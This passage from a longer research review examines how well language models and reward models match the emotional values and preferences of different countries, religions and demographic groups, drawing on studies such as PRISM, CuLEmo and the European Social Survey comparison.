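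People in different regions may also have talked about different things. Americans, for instance, asked about abortion more often than participants anywhere else, so if a model handled abortion badly, its ranking would suffer more in the United States. To reduce this problem, the researchers used equal numbers of conversations that were unguided, about personal values and about controversial subjects. The kind of conversation still affected the rankings. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, whereas Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

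People with different backgrounds often sent similar opening messages, so their preferences can be compared more directly. One cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Even when people sent practically the same message, they liked different answers, so the disagreement did not come only from their choice of subject.

The findings apply only indirectly to emotional support. The 22 main topics included managing relationships and health advice, but none was specifically about grief or loneliness. The researchers also told the models to answer in no more than 50 words, which leaves little room to comfort anyone. Replies that ended with a question tended to score higher, while refusals and statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" tended to score lower. These and other features of the replies explained only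 about 6% of the variation in scores.

### When only men or only White people choose

The PRISM researchers also simulated a developer who asks a small group to choose one model for everyone. They drew a group of participants and found the model the group rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited other people, using its average rating and how often people chose it when its reply was among those they saw. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, and with groups of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

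In the American sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Small groups also made worse choices than large ones, because ten people's opinions are a poor guide to a country's, however carefully a researcher selects the people. A diverse group of ten could therefore make a worse choice for a minority than a less diverse group of 100.

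When 100 White people chose the model, the average American in the sample was better off than when 100 representative people chose, but non-White participants were worse off. This is probably because White people form the majority, so an all-White group gives a more precise picture of what the majority likes. A developer who tracked only overall satisfaction would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

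This experiment tests choosing a model, which is a simpler decision than tuning one. The chosen model might fit some people poorly because of its developer's training methods, its pretraining text or the length of its answers, none of which changed with the raters. But the consequence for users is similar, since a narrow group's preferences determined which model everyone received.

### Why no model won more than 45% of the time

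Even the most popular model for the American sample came first only 45% of the time when participants saw it. This was well above the 25% expected from random choice, since participants usually saw it beside three other models. It would have come first less often if they had seen all 21 models.

The PRISM researchers conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population. That may be true, but the top model coming first less than 50% of the time does not by itself show that people want different things. Suppose everyone has identical tastes, three models are equally good, a fourth is somewhat better, and choices include some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the best model beats each rival in 71% of direct comparisons, it will come first among the four only about 45% of the time.

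A similar result could come from conflicting tastes, from random variation in how people rate, or from a model whose replies vary in quality from one message to the next. The disagreement over nearly identical messages suggests that differences between people contributed. The 45% figure does not measure how much they contributed, or how much of the disagreement is between demographic groups.

### Whose preferences existing reward models match

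PRISM can also be used to check finished reward models against the preferences of people whose demographics are known. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of replies that a participant had rated, they checked whether the model scored the participant's preferred reply higher. They then calculated the agreement rate for each demographic group and subtracted the lowest from the highest.

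The table gives the smallest and largest gaps among the nine models, in percentage points, and the number of models for which the groups differed significantly at the 5% level.

| Participants grouped by | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
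| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |

Differences were clearest by ethnicity, location and religion, and less consistent by gender and education. The gaps between religions probably look larger than they are, because dividing people into many religions leaves some very small groups, and the highest and lowest rates among many small groups will be far apart even by chance. Each participant also supplied several comparisons, so the results are less certain than they would be if each comparison came from a different person.

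Li and colleagues suggest that developers recruited preference raters unevenly across regions but fairly evenly by gender. This is plausible, but the researchers could not check it because developers often do not document their raters. They also found that the gap between locations was 8.1 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B, two reward models built on the same underlying model. Preference data can thus affect which groups a reward model fits, although Christian and colleagues showed that pretraining also affects reward models. The two sets of preference data may have differed in their prompts and replies as well as their raters.

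In a separate test, the researchers asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of a particular group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written from a non-religious perspective scored higher on average than those from any religious one. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with real participants because a language model answering as a Muslim or a Buddhist may produce a stereotype, and a low score might reflect bad writing rather than the view expressed.

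Li and colleagues also adjusted two reward models to give more similar scores to answers written for different groups. The average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. Agreement improved for groups that the models had fitted poorly, but it sometimes fell for groups they had fitted well. Both models also became less accurate on standard tests, and one model's score on ordinary chat fell from 91.6 to 81.8.

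### Where changing the raters may make little difference

Raters from different populations often agree, and when they do, changing the raters should have little effect on the model. In the study by Ali and colleagues, German and American participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of any of the five qualities, including emotional awareness. The two national groups were about as large as the groups of men and women, so a national difference in toxicity ratings as large as the gender difference would probably have shown up. The result is weak evidence about more distant populations, because both countries are wealthy and Western. The researchers did not tune separate models on German and American feedback, so they did not test whether the small differences in ratings would have affected a model.

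The PRISM rankings were stable at the extremes too. Cohere's Command, the top model overall, never fell below fifth place in any region, and the same three models always took the bottom three places. Participants also broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided about how important it was for an AI to reflect their own values, with scores that averaged 54 and varied widely. Feedback from one region may therefore be adequate for removing bad replies but not for choosing among good ones.

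Models can also give different advice from people when people largely agree on an emotional question. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected ten people's choices for each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. In one, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team and wonders whether to admit it. Nine out of ten people advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, advised admitting it on the grounds that vulnerability builds trust. The researchers noticed that, more broadly, models tended to encourage emotional expression where people favoured composure.

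When at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of cases. Some of these apparent failures may reflect small samples, since ten people chosen at random from an evenly divided population will produce a majority of eight or more about 11% of the time. But where the agreement is real, a model that departs from it misfits people in general rather than one neglected population. Adding raters from another country would not necessarily correct this, and a developer might do better to ask more of the existing raters about this kind of dilemma.

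People were divided on other dilemmas, but the models were much more uniform. Even when people split almost evenly, a single model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its answers on average. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, agreement on an action never averaged less than 83%. The choice of raters could matter most on these divided dilemmas, because a slight majority in one rater pool might be a minority in another. But ten raters per dilemma were too few to show whether the two sides differed in age, religion or nationality, or simply in temperament.

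## How the mismatch is measured and what has been found

Changing the raters can change a model, but to find out whether the finished model misfits anyone, researchers need to compare it with people from known groups. They have tested whether models can predict how people in a country would feel, examined the emotional tone of models' writing, and given models surveys that psychologists wrote for people. These tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

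### Predicting how people in a country would feel

In 2023, Shreya Havaldar and colleagues published an early test about pride and shame in the United States and Japan. It had only 19 questions, according to *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), and the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed little knowledge of culturally specific norms.

Belay and colleagues built a larger benchmark, CuLEmo, with 400 questions about events that might evoke different feelings in different countries, such as wearing black to a wedding or not tipping a waiter. It covers the United States, Mexico, Germany, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Emirates. For each country, at least five native speakers answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral (no specific emotion). The majority's choice became the country's label, and two more people voted if there was no majority.

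The labels for Germany and India agreed on only 29% of the questions. The closest pairs, Ethiopia with the Emirates and Germany with the Emirates, agreed on 55%. Much of the agreement between Germany and the Emirates could be chance. The label was neutral for 87% of questions in Germany and 58% in the Emirates, so both would be neutral about 50% of the time (0.87 × 0.58) even if their answers were unrelated. The researchers looked for events that divide cultures, so the low agreement does not mean that people in these countries feel differently about most of daily life.

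One question is how you would feel if your parents arranged a marriage for you without your input. The label was anger in the United States and the Emirates, and neutral in the other four countries. GPT-4 answered anger for all six, even though each prompt specified which country it lived in. GPT-4 seems to have applied one country's reaction everywhere, but some annotators may also have chosen neutral because they did not imagine the event happening to them, since it is hard to believe that most Germans would feel nothing about such a marriage.

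The table shows how often models' answers matched the country's label when the prompt named the country. The last column gives the best result among 11 models, in either language.

| Country | GPT-4, prompts in English | GPT-4, prompts in the local language | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | same | 65% |
| Mexico | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% | 61% |
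| Germany | 51% | 50% | 72% |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| India | 40% | 40% | 41% |

The high German score is misleading. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 87% there, compared with 72% for the best model, Mistral's small Ministral 8B. The same program would score 58% in the Emirates, three points below the best model. The scores therefore depend heavily on how often a model reports an emotion instead of answering "neutral", as well as on what it has learned about a culture.

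India's low score is harder to explain away. When Belay and colleagues asked only whether a feeling was positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi rose from 40% to 62%. This suggests that the model often recognised that an event was unpleasant but chose the wrong unpleasant emotion. That mistake could matter to users, since someone who feels guilty usually wants a different reply from someone who feels angry.

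A user's language also affects accuracy. GPT-4 matched Ethiopian answers 54% of the time in English but only 29% in Amharic, so it may misread Ethiopians' feelings more often when they write in Amharic. Belay and colleagues also conclude that naming the country improves accuracy, but their tables don't show this consistently. In Amharic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% with the country named and 53% without it. In Hindi, GPT-4 scored 40% with the country named and 41% without it.

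These scores are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison, because local people do not always match the majority either. If three of five annotators choose anger, an annotator picked at random has a 60% chance of matching the majority label. A model that scores 60% on such questions may predict the majority's answer about as well as a local person does.

### Newer models on harder questions

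In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on CEDAR, a larger benchmark with 14 possible emotions that covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. To build it, they used GPT-4.5 to turn descriptions of social situations into short stories. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the stories to address the reader as "you" and remove phrases that gave the emotion away. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 predicted the feeling in each language. The researchers kept the stories for which these predictions differed between languages, and native speakers supplied the final labels.

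On the 1,166 stories without pictures, the models' average accuracy ranged from 28% to 47%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, closely followed by GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 44%, but its accuracy varied widely by language, with 62% in English, 34% in Spanish and 30% in Japanese. GPT-4o's scores varied less, from 40% to 54%.

These figures are a poor guide to how often models misjudge feelings in general, because Dai and colleagues selected the stories most likely to be difficult. Their benchmark also leaves out cases where the models all make the same mistake in every language. If all three models had predicted anger in every language for the arranged marriage, the filter would have removed that story, even though people in different countries gave different answers.

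Models tended to choose energetic emotions too often and quiet ones too rarely. GPT-4o chose pleasant, energetic emotions such as happiness and amusement 14.2 percentage points more often than native speakers did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant, energetic ones such as anger and fear 10.6 points more often. A model with this tendency might treat resigned sadness as distress, or contentment as excitement. Dai and colleagues tested only predictions, so it remains unknown whether the models' replies are also too energetic.

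Prompting models in the local language did not reliably help. For stories with pictures, Google's Gemma 3 27B matched Japanese people's answers 30% of the time when the prompt was in Japanese, 44% when it was in English and 39% when it was in Arabic. A model that writes fluent Japanese may therefore not interpret feelings as Japanese people do.

### Which feelings models call ideal

A model may correctly predict that someone will feel sad but not whether that person would rather feel calm or excited. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of such preferences more directly, with questions based on Tsai's work on ideal affect. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to feel each of 39 states. Each model answered 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

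The researchers expected an American model or an English prompt to favour excitement, and a Chinese model or a Chinese prompt to favour calm. English prompts did produce higher ratings for excitement than Chinese ones, and ERNIE, the Chinese model, rated calm higher than GPT-4o did. But the expected differences in calm between the two languages and in excitement between the two models did not appear. The results followed the same pattern when the models described their ideal state in their own words.

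Hu and colleagues took their human benchmark from Tsai's 2006 study, in which Hong Kong Chinese valued calm more than European Americans did. The later meta-analysis found that this gap had closed or even reversed, so ERNIE's higher rating for calm may match an older description of cultural differences better than it matches people today. Models learn from text written over many years, so in tests of cultural knowledge generally, a model can agree with a benchmark because both are out of date.

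The study also includes only one language model from each country, so it cannot separate the effect of national origin from that of the many other differences between GPT-4o and ERNIE. A model's answers about its own imagined ideals may not influence what it says to users. For example, an assistant could rate excitement highly in a questionnaire and still respond calmly to someone who has just lost a parent.

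### The emotional tone of models' own writing

*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines the text models write rather than their answers to questionnaires. It introduces the term affective alignment for how closely the emotional and moral tone of a model's text matches that of a group of people. The paper compares models with liberal and conservative American Twitter users, classified by the political leaning of the news outlets those users shared.

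The researchers collected tweets about COVID-19 and about Roe v. Wade, the ruling on abortion rights that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022. They divided each subject into narrower topics, such as mask mandates, and had 36 models write 2,000 tweets on each topic. One program then estimated how strongly each tweet expressed 11 emotions, including anger, joy and optimism. Another looked for moral sentiments, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

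This gives two distributions for each topic: the mix of emotions in people's tweets and the mix in a model's. To compare them, He and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If pᵢ is the share of emotion i in people's tweets, qᵢ is its share in the model's, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the distance is

√(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ))

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no emotion in common. Affective alignment is 1 minus this distance. Suppose people's tweets about masks are 60% angry and 40% optimistic, and a model's are 20% angry and 80% optimistic. The average of the two mixes is 40% angry and 60% optimistic. The distance is about 0.35, so the alignment is about 0.65. He and colleagues also adjusted the emotion scores so that a difference between joy and love counts for less than one between joy and anger.

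It is hard to say how closely a model's emotional tone should match people's, so researchers in one study used the match between liberals and conservatives as a yardstick. Nearly all the models fell below it. Despite their disagreements, liberals and conservatives wrote tweets that were emotionally closer to each other's than to a typical model's. On mask mandates, for example, GPT-3.5 and a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism.

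All 36 models were closer to liberals than to conservatives on COVID-19, but they showed no significant leaning on abortion. According to He and colleagues, this may be because liberal voices dominated online discussion of COVID-19, whereas the abortion debate is much older and has left a more balanced record. They did not examine the models' training text to check this.

### Telling a model whose tone to adopt

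He and colleagues also tested "steering", which means telling the models to write from a liberal or a conservative viewpoint. On COVID-19, steering brought the emotional tone of eight of the 12 instruction-tuned models closer to that of the group they were imitating. It had almost no effect on models without instruction tuning.

Telling those eight models to write as a liberal or as a conservative brought their tone closer to both groups, not just the one named. The researchers think that the words "liberal" and "conservative" made the models write more like people arguing about politics in general. Writing as a conservative helped more, partly because it added some of the negative emotions that the models usually left out. But the models still resembled liberals more than conservatives even when they wrote as conservatives, and nearly all of them remained below the yardstick.

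A model with a low score here may still serve people well. An assistant could raise its affective alignment by copying the anger and disgust of political tweets, but few people would want that when they are upset. He and colleagues accept that the right level of alignment depends on how people use the model. Their result is more useful as evidence that models share a restrained and optimistic tone, and that a short instruction only partly changes it. They tested models from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the gap may be a different size now.

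### Answering as a Mexican, a Chilean or an American

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave models the survey that psychologists had used to compare emotional expression in Latin and European Americans. They tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model. The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-4o mini in the methods section but as o4-mini, a different model, in the appendix.

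Each prompt had the model answer as a Mexican, a Chilean or a white American of European descent. The prompt described a situation, such as doing badly on a test, and the model rated from 1 to 6 how strongly that person would express one emotion to friends and family. The Mexican and Chilean prompts were in Spanish. Models answered every question 190 times.

The researchers compared the ratings using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a group rates its expression of pride at 4 and the other half at 5, while a model always answers 3. Half the ratings would have to move one point and half two points, so the distance is 1.5. If the model always answered 1, the distance would be 3.5. The Jensen-Shannon distance would be 1 in both cases because it ignores the order of the ratings. A separate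 statistical test showed which distribution was higher.

All six models expressed engaging emotions, such as closeness and guilt, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as pride and anger. Latin Americans in the human study showed the same pattern, but European Americans showed the reverse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the error mainly to closeness and friendliness, which every model expressed strongly whatever the nationality. In five of the six models, the gap between these emotions and positive disengaging ones, such as pride, was widest for the American, but among people it was wider for Mexicans and Chileans.

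The models got some broader patterns right. All of them expressed positive emotions more strongly than negative ones, as people did. All but Mistral expressed anger and frustration more strongly than shame and guilt. But only Mistral and Qwen rated Latin Americans as more expressive overall. Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi rated European Americans higher, and the OpenAI model showed no significant difference.

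One table in the paper lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, while the text and the definitions in the appendix have them the other way round. The table seems to be wrong, which would affect these results if the mistake had carried over into the analysis. The researchers probably swapped the entries only in the table, because the text follows the human study and the discussion of the results also treats guilt as engaging.

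### How varied the answers are

A model could have the right average and still miss the range of people in a country. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this range with the effective number of categories, which is the exponential of the entropy:

N = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers at each point of the scale. If answers are spread evenly over all six points, N is 6. If half are at 4 and half at 5, N is 2. If 90% are at 5 and 10% at 4, N is only about 1.4, because the second category adds little variety.

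For the United States, the average was 4.94 among people and 2.79 among models. For Mexico it was 5.26 among people and 3.30 among models, and for Chile 5.26 and 3.23. Sometimes models did not vary at all. When the imagined American had done badly on a test, every model gave all the positive emotions the same rating in all 190 attempts. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, with an average correlation of 0.72 between two models' ratings and 0.47 between a model's ratings and people's.

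But the comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because the 198 Americans in the human study differed in age, temperament and experience, while the model received the same short description 190 times. One person answering the same question 190 times might also be very consistent. The low variety is a serious problem for researchers who want to use models in place of survey participants. For an assistant, it matters more whether its answers would change if it learned more about the particular person, which this experiment did not test.

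### Temperature, language and forced choice

Raising the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, had little effect on the variety of most models' ratings. This setting therefore probably doesn't explain why their answers were so uniform. Qwen was the main exception. Its effective number of categories for the American rose by 3.4, but its ratings then matched the human findings less well. The OpenAI model couldn't be tested this way because it allowed only its default temperature.

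Switching the Mexican and Chilean prompts from Spanish to English was more useful, and brought all six models closer to the human findings overall. The largest improvement was on the finding that the gap between positive engaging and positive disengaging emotions is wider among Latin Americans, which five models matched more closely. Three also came closer on Latin Americans' greater overall expressiveness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models have learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish. Alternatively, a model may use the rating scale differently in the two languages. The original test always compared Latin Americans in Spanish with European Americans in English, so a difference in scale use could look like a difference between cultures.

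Finally, the researchers replaced the ratings with a choice between two options. In one version, the model chose which of two emotions a person would express more strongly, and in another, which of two people would express a given emotion more. To match the human results, a model would need less than 50% in the middle column of the table and more than 50% in the last.

| Model | Chose the engaging emotion for a European American | Chose the Latin American as more expressive |
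|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 55% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 86% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 82% |
| Phi 4 | 64% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 2% |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi rated European Americans as more expressive than Latin Americans when they rated each person separately, but correctly chose Latin Americans in a direct comparison. These models seem to encode the difference without applying it in separate ratings. Mistral and Qwen did the reverse, giving the right answer in separate ratings and the wrong one in the direct comparison. Whether a model appears to have this cultural knowledge can therefore depend on the question format, and neither format resembles a conversation.

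The bias towards engaging emotions was more persistent. Only Gemini lost it, though it shrank to about 55 choices in 100 in the OpenAI model and DeepSeek. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that a support chatbot with this bias could seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve. The warning is reasonable, but the models in their study spoke as an American rather than talking with American users. A model that overestimates how much friendliness Americans express may not be too friendly towards them itself.

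### Comparing models with individual Europeans

Averages for whole countries can hide large differences between religions and classes. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study from Ghent University, compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and several Mistral models, and answered in English.

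The survey questions concern stated values and opinions, such as trust in other people, obedience, climate change and the rights of gay couples. They do not cover how people want others to respond to their feelings, so the study can only suggest where emotional misfit might occur. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. For each respondent and question, the alignment score is

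1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a respondent answers 5 on a five-option question and the model answers 2, the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The researchers averaged these scores over all questions that every model answered. The table gives some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models. In each row, the first group's answers are closer to the models' answers.

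| Groups compared | Gap in alignment | Equivalent on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 points |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 points |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 points |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 points |

More educated, richer and less religious people tended to be closer to the models. The largest gap, between Swedes and Bulgarians, is less than half a point on a five-option question. Small average gaps could still hide strong disagreement on particular subjects. Wightman and colleagues point out that some questions concern homosexuality and gender equality, on which models either refused to answer or supported equal rights. Part of the religious gap may therefore come from a few political questions and be weak evidence of a mismatch over grief or comfort.

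The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted the data so that every country had the same mix of age, income, religion and other traits. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores. Country and 15 social traits together explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation was among people who share a nationality and a similar background.

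These proportions depended on the questions. In 21 of the survey's questions, respondents say how similar they are to a fictional person, such as one who values a certain way of life. On these more personal questions, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and social traits explained more. If emotional values behave like personal values, a test that compares only countries could miss much of the misfit. Religion deserves particular attention because it also produced the widest gaps when researchers compared reward models with PRISM participants' preferences.

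The overall scores are less informative than the gaps between groups. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average alignment, 0.745, while GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium had the lowest, 0.581. But Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale. On a five-option question, the middle answer is never more than two points from anyone's, so it always scores at least 0.6. A model can therefore come fairly close to everybody in this study by expressing no strong view. In a conversation about someone's divorce, the same habit might be tactful or seem evasive.

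### Evidence that models and people share emotional meanings

Other studies find considerable agreement between models and people. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable idea. The researchers collected the features that responded to words associated with 26 emotions, in English and Chinese.

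In both languages, these features arranged words largely by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how much energy they convey), two dimensions that psychologists have long used to describe human emotion. The features also predicted how people had rated 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Features that the two languages shared predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, which suggests that the models use much the same emotional concepts in English and Chinese.

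Wu and colleagues' predictions were less accurate when they were fitted to one language and tested on the other. They were also less accurate for arousal than for valence. Arousal separates excitement from calm, so the models matched people less well on a dimension that matters for ideal affect. Dai and colleagues found that models choose energetic emotions too often, which suggests a similar weakness, though they tested different models in a different way.

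Wu and colleagues also changed the models' tone by strengthening the features for a chosen emotion while the models wrote. Gemma normally described a moving painting with admiration, but called it "an insult" when the researchers strengthened the features for anger. The models could therefore write in emotional tones that they rarely use by default.

In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 rate the emotional associations of words for social identities, behaviours and settings. They compared these ratings with those of people in the United States, France and Germany. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones, but they were often too extreme and tended to be more accurate in English.

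A strong correlation can hide this kind of exaggeration. If people rate three words at 4, 5 and 6 and a model rates them at 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect because both sets of ratings are evenly spaced and in the same order. Yet the model rates a mildly unpleasant word as terrible and a mildly pleasant one as delightful. An assistant that exaggerated users' feelings in the same way could respond with too much alarm or enthusiasm even if it understood everything they wrote.

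These findings are compatible with the failures in other tests. They make poor understanding of emotional language a less likely cause of the mismatch, but they do not show whether a model is cheerful, quiet or practical at the right times.

### Whether users feel badly served

None of these studies asked people whether a model's reply suited them, and matching a population more closely would not guarantee that a model's replies did. For example, someone who is furious about losing a job may want a calm listener, so a model that answered with equal fury might help less even though it resembled that person more. A model can also predict people's feelings correctly without responding to them as people want.

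A more direct test would measure how people in several countries want to feel and how they like others to respond to them, then let them discuss a real problem with a model and ask whether the reply felt right. To separate misfit from bad writing, researchers could show each person several equally well-written replies that differ in warmth, length or readiness to give advice. If people's choices followed their emotional values, and the model's usual reply was further from some groups' choices than from others', that would be much stronger evidence of misfit than a low score on a survey.

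Earlier studies include parts of such a test. PRISM participants rated replies to their own messages, but grief and loneliness were not among the main topics. Raters in the study of empathic templates judged replies to strangers on Reddit. Asking users also has limits. A survey of current users would miss anyone who stopped using a chatbot because they found its comfort useless, and some users may enjoy a flattering reply that leaves them no better off.

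Another limitation is that the newest models in the studies of emotion, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025. Wightman and colleagues tested newer models, but only on stated values. Their results give little reason to assume that each new version fits people better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.581 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.591, while DeepSeek V4 scored 0.608 and V3 scored 0.611.

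## Whether missing feedback is the cause

Several things besides the choice of raters can cause a finished model to misfit a population's emotional values. To separate these causes, researchers need to change one and hold the others constant.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Starting model | All tuning data |
| Example answers | Answers the model learns to imitate | Starting model and later tuning |
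| Prompt language | Language of the prompt | Model and question |
| Written principles | Principles | Judging model and candidate replies |
| Rater pool | Raters | Everything else |
| General push towards pleasant replies | Whether the model is tuned | Starting model, tested with several rater pools |

Much of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after tuning. Tuning combines the effects of the example answers, the raters' choices and the raters' instructions, so this comparison can show that tuning matters but not which part of it does. Most of these studies also measure opinions rather than responses to feelings.

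### American opinions before and after tuning

The best-known early comparison is by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, then compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their alignment score for each question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

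where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's spread of answers and the group's, and N is the number of options. The table gives average scores for an OpenAI model with pretraining only and for one tuned with human feedback.

| Group of Americans | davinci, pretraining only | text-davinci-003, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
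| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Models that were only pretrained were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003 fitted every group in the table worse than davinci did, including liberals. One reason is that it typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a two-option question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores only 0.6.

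Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had college degrees. They warn that this resemblance does not show who rated OpenAI's commercial models, since those raters' demographics were not public. The resemblance is also imperfect, because the tuned models fitted American Muslims relatively poorly even though some of InstructGPT's raters were from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the models with pretraining only, so human feedback does not always shift a model toward these groups.

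All nine models fitted people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. The models with only pretraining had no raters at all, so the cause must lie at least partly in their training text or in the way the test measures opinions. InstructGPT had almost no raters over 65, which might explain part of its poor fit with that group.

### Opinions in seven countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) made a similar comparison across countries. It used four chat models built on Meta's Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, along with their public earlier versions. The models answered 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had also answered.

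Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians before tuning and 4.5 points more after. The gap between the US and China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 had agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but its chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The US gaps with Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other chat models followed similar trends.

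This pattern fits the idea that tuning favours Western views, but we can learn little from it about raters. In Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), Michael Ryan remarked that annotators are often from Southeast Asia, even though the resulting values look Western. He suspected a bias in the annotation process and left the question to future work. Raters may apply a developer's standards instead of their own, which OpenAI encouraged by screening raters for agreement with its researchers. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should prioritise. Hiring raters in Manila may therefore add few Filipino values to a model.

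### Dialects, languages and lost diversity

Tuning can also put some groups at a disadvantage by improving a model more for others. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a game in which speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English described a secret word for another player to guess. Before tuning, the models guessed the word about equally badly in all three dialects, with accuracy of roughly 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral.

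Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one version of Mistral, it raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning then changed the results much less, so the example answers account for more of this gap than the ratings used in preference tuning. A model that misunderstands a Nigerian user may console that user badly, but the cause would be the misunderstanding rather than a difference in emotional values.

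The results for nine languages also depended on the examples used for tuning. Tuning never significantly reduced reading comprehension, and usually improved it. On a second task, finding answers in a passage, models tuned on some non-English examples improved in most of the nine languages, but Zephyr declined significantly in six. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, while about 13% of the examples behind the Tülu model were in other languages, mostly by accident.

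In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied whether tuning makes models' answers less diverse. They compared five pairs of models, and in most pairs only one model had been tuned on preferences. Each model imitated many different people and answered as each of them, naming the colour they associated with words such as "optimism" and "jealousy", or judging which animals and politicians were most alike.

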